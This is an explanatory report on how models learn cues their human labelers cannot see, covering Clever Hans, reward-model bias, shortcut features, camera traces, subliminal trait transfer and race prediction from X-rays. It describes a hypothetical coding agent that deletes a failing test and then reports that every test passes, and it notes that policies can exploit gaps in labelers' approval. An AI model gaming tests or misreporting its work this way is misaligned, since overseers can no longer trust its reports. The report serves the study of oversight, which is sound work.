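# Oversight when models use cues their human labelers cannot perceive

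## What labelers see, what models see, and how labels train models

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. People sort photographs into categories, mark answers right or wrong, or choose the better of two replies, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those judgments. These people are called labelers, and their judgments are called labels. A labeler relies on cues, which are properties of the material or the situation that carry information about the answer. The model may reach the same label using other cues in the same material that the labeler overlooked or could not have perceived, and someone who checks only the labels will not notice.

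Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a forefoot, and he also seemed to read numerals and know the calendar. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched for tricks and found none. Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. The psychologist Carl Stumpf and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests in October and November. *Clever Hans*, Pfungst's 1907 book, describes those tests.

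Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. He showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes hiding the number from everyone else present. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 where the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated the problems knowing the totals, Hans got 29 of 31.

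Pfungst also varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials where the questioner was in view and in 6% of those where the questioner was certainly out of view. An earlier attempt used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual cue.

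Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected count, the questioner's tension eased, the head jerked upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head jerked by at most a fifth of a millimeter. To confirm the explanation, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. The horse's mistakes had also misled people, because a slightly late jerk produced one extra tap, which looked like a miscount.

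Pfungst did not watch the training, so his account of how Hans learned the cue is a reconstruction. Von Osten, who thought he was teaching arithmetic, had set out wooden pins and counting balls, spoken the number words, and given Hans a carrot for each correct answer. The pins and words changed from lesson to lesson, but the same upward jerk came before each reward. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the lesson to machine learning, where a system "may simply learn the cue that is rewarded." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Hans to an image classifier, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognized pictures of horses almost perfectly because many of them carried a copyright tag. The classifier's accuracy score did not show that it was relying on the tag.

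### From labels to a trained model

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a probability for each possible category. Training compares those probabilities with the labeler's choice to compute a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the chosen category a low probability. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Because the loss depends only on the model's output and the label, not the labeler's reasons, relying on a copyright tag that predicts the label lowers the loss just as well as relying on the shape of a horse.

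Categories do not suit open-ended text, where there may be a thousand acceptable answers. Developers therefore often ask labelers to compare two responses to the same query and pick the better one. From many such choices they train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out the usual rule for turning scores into predicted choices. If $r(Q,R)$ is the score of response $R$ to query $Q$, then the probability that a labeler prefers $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

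$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(r(Q,R_1) - r(Q,R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict that labelers will choose each response half the time. A one-point lead predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train another model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting human judgments of a model's outputs, fitting a reward model to those judgments, and training the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the model trained in the last step a policy because it chooses what to write or do,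 and they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. The reward model is trained on labelers' approval and scores far more responses than they could read. Where approval differs from real quality, the policy can gain reward by exploiting the difference, as Casper and colleagues point out.

All this assumes that labelers can tell a good response from a bad one. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI behavior correctly on tasks that an unaided person cannot evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions, one from Amodei and colleagues (2016) about making good use of scarce human attention, and one from Bowman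 and colleagues (2022) about overseeing systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

One family of proposals splits a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Another, debate, has models argue against each other before a weaker judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether either works on loosely defined research tasks, where even the parts may be hard to judge. *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production.

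### Labels and truth

This report uses V for the cues the labeler uses and U for unseen cues, which the model can use but the labeler did not. L is the label, and Y is the truth that the label is meant to record. In medicine, L might be a radiologist's reading of a scan and Y whether the patient has cancer. A biopsy result is an outcome, meaning a measurement of Y that does not use the radiologist's judgment.

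Ordinary training uses only the labels, L, and not the correct answers, Y. Suppose a labeler answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A model that copies every label also gets 80. A model that differs from the labeler on ten questions gets 90 right if the labeler was wrong on all ten, and 70 if the labeler was right on all ten. Either way, it agrees with 90% of the labels, so a test scored against the labels cannot distinguish the two cases. Training on those labels also counts the ten corrections in the first case as errors.

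For Hans, V was the numeral on the card, U the questioner's head movement, L the carrot and Y the right number. Von Osten knew the arithmetic, so L and Y rarely differed. The head movement conveyed nothing beyond the questioner's own knowledge, so Hans could be right only by luck when the questioner didn't know the answer. Some other unseen cues carry information about Y that no labeler had, and a model that uses them well could become more accurate than the people who trained it.

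### Four ways a cue can go unseen

Why a labeler missed a cue decides what, if anything, would bring it to light.

Some cues are imperceptible. A digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and the software that compressed it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reported that image models encode these traces, including ones that people may be unable to see, and that the traces can make the models better or worse at recognizing what a picture shows. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the training data. Different subjects go with different camera settings. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

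To test whether such pairings matter, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed every image in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs labeled by what they show, with one of 22 JPEG settings. They tied each category to one setting, loosely in some versions of the data and tightly in others, and trained a model on each version. The tighter the tie, the better the model could tell the settings apart. Strong ties made the model noticeably worse at classifying the original test photographs, but more accurate on test images that kept the same tie. The natural ties in ImageNet are far weaker than the strongest artificial ones, but they also had an effect. A model trained with them removed was worse at identifying the compression settings than one trained on the original images. Sensitivity to such traces can also be useful, and they found that it partly explains why some image models are good at spotting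 AI-generated pictures. A more troubling example comes from medicine, where models can recognize a patient's recorded race from X-rays in which doctors see no sign of it.

Other cues are missing from the material labelers receive. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passes every test, but the log shows that the agent deleted the one test that failed. A labeler who sees only the report will approve it, just as they would approve an honest report with the same wording. Casper and colleagues discuss this problem as partial observability, which means seeing only part of the state of the world that a judgment depends on. Their example is a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping an object, because people judged it from flat images. A more careful labeler would do no better in either case, because the material doesn't show what separates good work from bad.

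Labelers can also see a cue without understanding it. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 77 research-level mathematics problems and had each problem's author grade the proofs. The flawed proofs often contained just one false claim or unjustified assumption, stated confidently and sometimes called a "well-known result." Different models sometimes made the same false step, which a reader could mistake for independent confirmation. These expert graders did catch the flaws, and when several people graded the same answer, they agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time. But they were grading their own problems, and ordinary checking is less thorough. Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that referees of long papers do not always check every line and rely on a trained sense of whether an argument "smells"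 right. AI-written proofs can pass that test while containing elementary mistakes. A false step that an expert grader uses as a cue can therefore be an unseen cue for a labeler who checks less closely.

Labelers can see the last kind of cue but ignore it. The usual example is the length of an answer, which any labeler can notice but most would not count as a reason to prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one surface feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared the choices of reward models with the majority vote of three people. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The models they tested chose the padded version of an answer about 60% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites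 work by Eisenstein and colleagues showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight tilt toward length already in the preference data.

That tilt complicates the example. If longer answers sway labelers without their noticing, then length is partly a cue they use and belongs under V, even if they would say otherwise. The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues helps sort the features. Reward models and people disagreed in only about 15% of pairs on list formatting, so labelers seem to share the models' preference for lists. They disagreed in more than half of pairs on jargon and vagueness, and the models' preferences there are much harder to attribute to the labelers' own.

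### Which side knows more

In all four cases, the model has access to something the labeler did not use. Labelers also commonly have information that the model lacks. For example, a radiologist may label a scan after reading the biopsy report, while the model receives only the scan. Because the label depends on the report, the best the model can do is learn how often scans that look like this one received that label. The labels may therefore be better than anything the model could produce.

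When the model has more information than the labeler, the labels may be worse than what the model could produce, and the labeler will have trouble noticing. Scalable oversight addresses this case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the field's problem as supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more information. A model and a labeler can read the same proof, and only one may be able to find the gap in it.

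A labeler and a model can each have information the other lacks. In von Osten's courtyard, the questioner knew the answer to the sum, while the horse responded to head movements the questioner didn't know he was making. Pfungst could work out which information the horse was using because he controlled what the questioner and the horse each saw, and because anyone can check a sum. Overseers of an advanced AI system may be unable to do either. It is still an open question when training leads a model to use cues its labelers cannot see, when this does harm and when it improves on the labelers' judgment, and whether people who cannot see the cues can tell which of these has happened.

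## How training leads a model to rely on cues the labelers did not use

Suppose labelers sort photographs by whether they show a bird, and they decide by looking for the bird. Their label, L, then depends only on V, the cue they used. For anyone who already knows V, an unseen cue U carries no further information about the label:

$$P(L \mid V, U) = P(L \mid V).$$

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Models trained on these labels often use U, even though conditional independence seems to imply that they have nothing to gain from it. One reason is that the model has only an imperfect estimate of V from the image, and U can make up for errors in that estimate. The other reason is that the equation may be false. Labelers make mistakes, and if those mistakes depend on U, even a model that reads V perfectly can predict the labels better by using U.

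### When the model reads the labelers' cue badly

Suppose half of the images contain a bird and the labelers always spot it. The model reads V correctly in 90% of images. U is a trace in the image file, perhaps left by the cameras that bird photographers prefer, and it matches V in 95% of the training images. Suppose also that U is equally likely to match V whether or not the model reads V correctly.

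The model's reading of the bird is right and U is wrong in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of images, while only U is right in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so when the two conflict, the odds are 19 to 9 that U is right. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the model follows. The best predictor's answers therefore follow U alone. They agree with the labelers 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that relied on its own reading.

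In a setting where birds and cameras are unrelated, a predictor that follows U falls to 50% accuracy, which is chance, while one that detects the bird still gets 90%. U was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. A test on more images from the original collection would have favored the model that used U.

The result changes if the model reads V correctly 99% of the time. Conflicts in which the reading is right now make up 4.95% of images, and conflicts in which U is right make up 0.95%. The odds are 99 to 19 for the reading, so V wins every conflict. The switch comes at 95%, where the model's reading becomes as reliable as U. More generally, if the reading is right with probability $a$ and U matches V with probability $b$, the evidence from the two adds up:

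$$\log\frac{P(\text{bird})}{P(\text{no bird})} = \pm\log\frac{a}{1-a} \;\pm\; \log\frac{b}{1-b},$$

where each term is positive if that cue points to a bird and negative if it doesn't. The formula also shows that U keeps some influence after it stops deciding the answer. At 99%, the model should be more than 99.9% sure when the two cues agree, but only 84% sure when they conflict. That influence disappears only as the reading becomes perfect. Still, better perception steadily removes this kind of reliance, which is one reason to expect more capable models to have less of it.

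### When the labelers' mistakes depend on the cue

Better perception does not help when the mistakes are in the labels. Suppose a quarter of the photographs came from one camera, and half of those show birds, as in the rest of the collection. The labelers reached this batch at the end of a long shift and missed 60% of its birds, but labeled everything else correctly.

A model that identifies every bird correctly disagrees with the labels on 7.5% of all images, while one that recognizes the camera and answers "no bird" for every image from that camera disagrees on only 5%. Training on these labels therefore favors the second model, even though it misses every bird that camera photographed. Improving the model's perception would not fix this, because it would only make the camera easier to recognize.

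This can happen even when the labelers are right most of the time. If they had missed only 20% of the birds in that batch, the best yes-or-no answer would still be "bird." But training usually scores probabilities, and the model could lower its loss by giving each bird in that batch an 80% chance of the label "bird" instead of 100%. In the same way, a model can learn to predict errors that depend on what labelers believe, which are more harmful than the errors of a tired shift.

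The two causes need different remedies. If the model is poor at detecting birds, training it on extra images in which birds and cameras no longer go together would teach it to look for the bird. Those images wouldn't correct the labels where a bird was missed, so someone has to relabel those images.

### Why easy cues come first

The model learns to read V during training and reads it badly at first, although the bird example treated its reading of V as fixed. A cue that is easy to detect therefore has an early advantage, even over one the model could eventually read almost perfectly.

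Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out this advantage for linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into separate features, each with a number $\lambda$ that sets its speed. After training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of a feature still unlearned is

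$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

If one feature has ten times the $\lambda$ of another, 63% of the slow feature is still unlearned when only 1% of the fast one is. A feature shared by most of the training examples gets a large $\lambda$, and shortcuts are often shared this widely. In Waterbirds, an image dataset that researchers built to study the problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land.

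Lim and colleagues also found that the fast features keep more weight in the network's output after training, as long as the examples within each group vary. On real images, with more complex networks, the shortcut predicted the correct label less well than the intended cue did, but it lined up better with the features that the network learns fastest. In the bird example, by contrast, the best possible predictor used U because U was more reliable. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background matches it only 95% of the time, so a predictor that could see the bird perfectly would not need the background.

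In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits whose color usually indicated the answer. The networks learned to use color almost at once and came to rely mainly on shape only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on color, although the noise carried no information about the answer. The bird example suggests that this happens because noise makes a shape harder to read, while a digit's overall color stays easy to see. Updating the network on smaller batches of examples weakened the reliance on color. The paper's mathematical explanation of the batch effect assumes that the network has separate parts for color and shape, so the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

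### Non-robust features

The idea that classifiers use real patterns people can't see became prominent through research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these examples, which researchers had mostly treated as aberrations, come from patterns that do predict the correct category. They pointed out that training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

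They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two categories, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$ of small changes:

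$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but small changes can cancel or reverse the correlation.

To test whether such features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled. They altered each image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a new target category, then labeled it with that category. A person might see an obvious dog labeled "cat." In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible content had almost no connection with the labels. In another, every category had a fixed target, so dogs might always be labeled as cats and the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer.

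They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier trained with random targets got about 63% right and the one trained with fixed targets about 44%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for ordinary training. The fixed-target result is more striking because a classifier that had learned the visible pattern would have labeled dogs as cats. In both cases, what the classifiers learned from the invisible changes carried over to unaltered photographs.

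Li, Wang and colleagues later disputed this interpretation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They built images containing mainly non-robust features and used them to train models by several methods. They measured each model's accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved with the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.65 with ordinary labeled training but only 0.14 with a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy pictures. Images containing mainly robust features scored 0.88 and 0.86. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. That is a good reason to doubt that the features capture much of what an image shows, but they still predict labels, which is all that a model trained on labels needs.

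A second dispute is about what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many are small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the dataset. If so, the line between U and V is less sharp than it looks, because the model may be using a fragment of what the labelers saw. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs," which exploit blind spots in one trained model. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for the possibility of such bugs. An adversarial example alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a real cue, and performance on unaltered test photographs is much better evidence.

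### Traces of the camera and the file

Non-robust features are hard to name, but the traces that cameras and image software leave in photographs are easier to study because researchers can often look up the settings or change them.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 encoders, which are models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers how the image had been processed. With encoders trained to match images to captions, the classifier could pick the correct JPEG compression level out of six more than 80% of the time.

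To test for camera traces, the researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95% of each one so that the subject could not reveal the camera. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier correctly identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The traces also affected which pictures the encoders placed close together. In one version of CLIP, a well-known caption-trained model, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 53% in one model trained on ImageNet's categories.

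Stojnić and colleagues traced this sensitivity to pairings between subjects and settings, which they measured with Cramér's V (not to be confused with the cue V). This statistic is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Between JPEG settings and image categories, it was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Both values are small, but models trained on the larger version encoded more of the traces, and the traces interfered more with their recognition of what a picture showed. The two versions differ in many other ways, and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison doesn't establish whether the stronger pairing was the cause.

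Their experiment with artificially paired JPEG settings is stronger evidence, because they changed only the compression. The 22 settings combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing color. A probability, $p$, set how often an image received its category's own setting instead of a random one, and Cramér's V was close to $p$. Only strong pairings noticeably lowered accuracy on the original test photographs. Stronger pairings also made the model better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had paired none of these with the categories. The model seems to have become more sensitive to faint pixel-level traces in general. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the middle layers encoded the traces most clearly and the deeper layers began to discard them, but with strong pairings the deeper layers kept them.

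Compression is something a researcher can apply afterward, but camera settings are not. For those, Stojnić and colleagues turned to a version of LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and used the roughly 40 million pictures that still carried camera information. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three sets of 6.4 million images each. One kept the natural association between topics and camera settings, with a Cramér's V of 0.255. They strengthened it to 0.396 in another set and weakened it to 0.166 in the third. Models trained on the strengthened set were the most easily distracted by camera differences and the worst at recognizing categories. Models trained on the weakened set were the best at recognizing categories. The results were less clear on how well the models could identify the settings themselves. (The natural figure of 0.255 is not directly comparable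 with ImageNet's 0.047, because the settings and categories are different.)

They then tried two ways to reduce the sensitivity. The first randomly blurs training images, shifts their colors or turns them gray, which damages the traces more than the subject. The second leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a linear layer that transforms its output. Training alternates between a small classifier, which learns to predict the compression setting from the transformed output, and the layer, which learns to make those predictions as uninformative as possible while keeping the transformed output close to the original. The table gives results for one network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

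| Method | JPEG level identified (%) | Manufacturer identified (%) | Category accuracy (%) | Shift due to JPEG (points) | Shift due to camera (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The last two columns show how much accuracy changes depending on which comparison images share the test image's compression or camera type. Using both methods nearly eliminates the change due to JPEG compression and halves the change due to the camera. Some traces remain, since the JPEG level and manufacturer can still be identified at rates above chance, which is about 17% for the JPEG level and 11% for the manufacturer.

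The combination lowers category accuracy by 1.7 points. Some of the lost accuracy may not have reflected real recognition, because ImageNet's test photographs probably share the natural pairings of its training photographs. Results on unusual images support this reading. Altering the training images raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. When Stojnić and colleagues added the layer to widely used models, it often improved accuracy on unusual images, with the largest gains in the models most sensitive to the traces. It sometimes lowered accuracy in less sensitive models.

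Training the layer on JPEG settings alone also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera. Removing one known trace can therefore weaken others, which is encouraging for cues that nobody has identified. But all of these are faint traces in the pixels, and other kinds of unseen cues might be unaffected.

Stojnić and colleagues also trained classifiers on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These classifiers were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as ones trained on real photographs. The generator may have reproduced the processing traces from its own training data, along with their links to particular subjects. If so, a model can pass on imperceptible cues through the data it generates.

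### Traits passed on through data that models write

Language models write much of the text that developers use to train other language models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. A model called the teacher receives an instruction saying that it loves, for example, owls. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher with no such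 instruction. Finally, they ask both students to name a favorite animal. If the trait has passed through the numbers, the first student names the teacher's animal more often than the control does.

The number lists serve as labels here because the student is trained to reproduce them. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it writes, so the labels depend on something the student never saw. This resembles the example in which tired labelers missed the birds in one camera's images. Even a student that is excellent at continuing lists could lower its loss by shifting its behavior toward the teacher's, so greater skill at the task would not remove the incentive to do this.

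The effect can be very large, but it varies by trait and model. Van der Weijden and colleagues extended the test to politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Students named a few animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that loved those animals, and Ministral, another model, showed almost no effect for any trait. To look for a sign of the trait in the data, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

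*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how numbers can carry a liking for pandas. The researchers found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. Adding that direction makes the model talk about pandas and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it tends to write. A student that learns to add nearly the same direction will match the teacher's numbers better, and it will also acquire the liking. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing, the numbers passed on almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of it. The side effects on numbers differ between models, which would explain why the trait passes most easily between copies of the same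 model.

Cloud and colleagues also found that the effect depended on a shared starting point. They argued mathematically that if teacher and student start with the same parameters, a training step on the teacher's output tends to move the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect did not appear in their tests between independently initialized models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, suggested that subliminal learning occurs under a much narrower condition. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. The researchers found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing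 instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student of a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the training prompt and 12.9% with an empty prompt. Its rate before training was 8.9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behavior.

The part of this conclusion about LoRA has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.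 But with 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a smaller set many times did not have the same effect.

Feng and colleagues propose that the preference is a simple change that accounts for many of the teacher's numbers at once. A student with few examples and no limit on how much it can change can memorize the numbers instead. Adopting the preference becomes the better option when the student's changes are limited or it has more examples than it can easily memorize. This is close to the explanation for why networks learn shortcuts. It also means that limiting how much a model can change, a common precaution against unwanted changes, can strengthen this one. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can get, not how strong it usually is. They also tested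 students under the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't contradict the finding that transfer depends on the prompt. An overseer who tests a model under a different prompt could miss the trait.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer when training all the weights of the small model Pythia-160M. A shared starting point was not strictly necessary, since traits also passed between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but the effect was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were versions of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19% did, and their typical gain was 0.8 percentage points instead of 35. The strongest transfers between different Pythia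 models often came after enough training to damage the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also showed that part of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. These artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Reading the lists would not reveal this part of the signal, but someone who knew to compare the frequencies could find it. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a preference passes through ordinary prose even after every mention of the favored subject is filtered out. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference that remained.

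Such data can also transmit useful skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. This student became better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

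## What medical images reveal to models but not to doctors

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested that assumption by training image models to predict patients' self-reported race. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one, so it is surprising that a chest X-ray would reveal it.

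Their three main datasets held about 680,000 chest X-rays of more than 200,000 patients from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They trained a model on one dataset, then tested it on new patients from that dataset and on patients from the other two. Testing on outside data, called external validation, helps detect whether a model has learned only patterns specific to one hospital.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a model scores each X-ray for how likely the patient is to be Black, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The models had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the training dataset and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other datasets. (The paper's summary gives 0.91 to 0.99 for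 external validation, but the highest figure in the detailed external results is 0.98.) Models trained on chest CT scans had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 in external tests, and a model trained on mammograms had an AUC of 0.81 on new patients from its own dataset.

### Searching for the cue

Gichoya and colleagues then checked for ordinary explanations, such as the models picking up body size or a disease that is more common in one group. They tried to predict race from those facts alone, without the image.

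| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

The models also predicted race about as well from X-rays with no sign of disease as from the whole collection. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, barely lowered the AUC. These results make the simplest explanations unlikely, but they don't fully rule out body build, because body-mass index is calculated only from height and weight, and an X-ray shows much more about a person's shape.

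The researchers next degraded the images to find out where the cue was. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. The models could still predict race with either filter until the filtering was severe. Some of the high-pass images looked so unlike X-rays that the radiologists on the team could not tell what they were, yet models trained on them still predicted race well. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it stayed above chance.

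The team also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to performance, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that seemed to affect a model's predictions most lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The cue appeared to be spread across the image, so there was no obvious region to show a doctor or remove from a model's input.

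Radiologists usually don't know a patient's race and can't read it from the scan, so Gichoya and colleagues concluded that if a diagnostic model relied on race and made more mistakes for one group, the radiologist checking its work could not tell that the errors were race-specific. A radiologist who reads the scan independently might still catch individual errors, but seeing the pattern takes records that link many patients' errors to their race. The researchers therefore recommended that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible, and that developers test performance separately by race, sex and age.

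### What the models might be detecting

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) proposed that models predict race by detecting confounders, which are other traits that happen to differ between groups in a dataset. They trained a model on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from 99,909 Stanford patients and tested it at Cedars-Sinai, a medical center in Los Angeles. The model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 and age to within about nine years, but its AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71.

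The researchers then built datasets in which race and sex were linked to different degrees. When men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients, the AUC for predicting race was 0.57. It rose toward 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex, as the datasets approached one in which every White patient was male and every other patient female. Linking race with age had a similar effect. In the reverse experiment, linking race to sex or age barely changed how well models predicted sex or age, which suggests that the videos contained little independent information about race.

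So a confounder can be enough to produce race prediction, but it is less clear whether confounders explain the X-ray results. Those scores were much higher, and Gichoya and colleagues had reached only 0.65 by combining age, sex, disease and body build. Duffy and colleagues said they could not extend their findings to other kinds of imaging.

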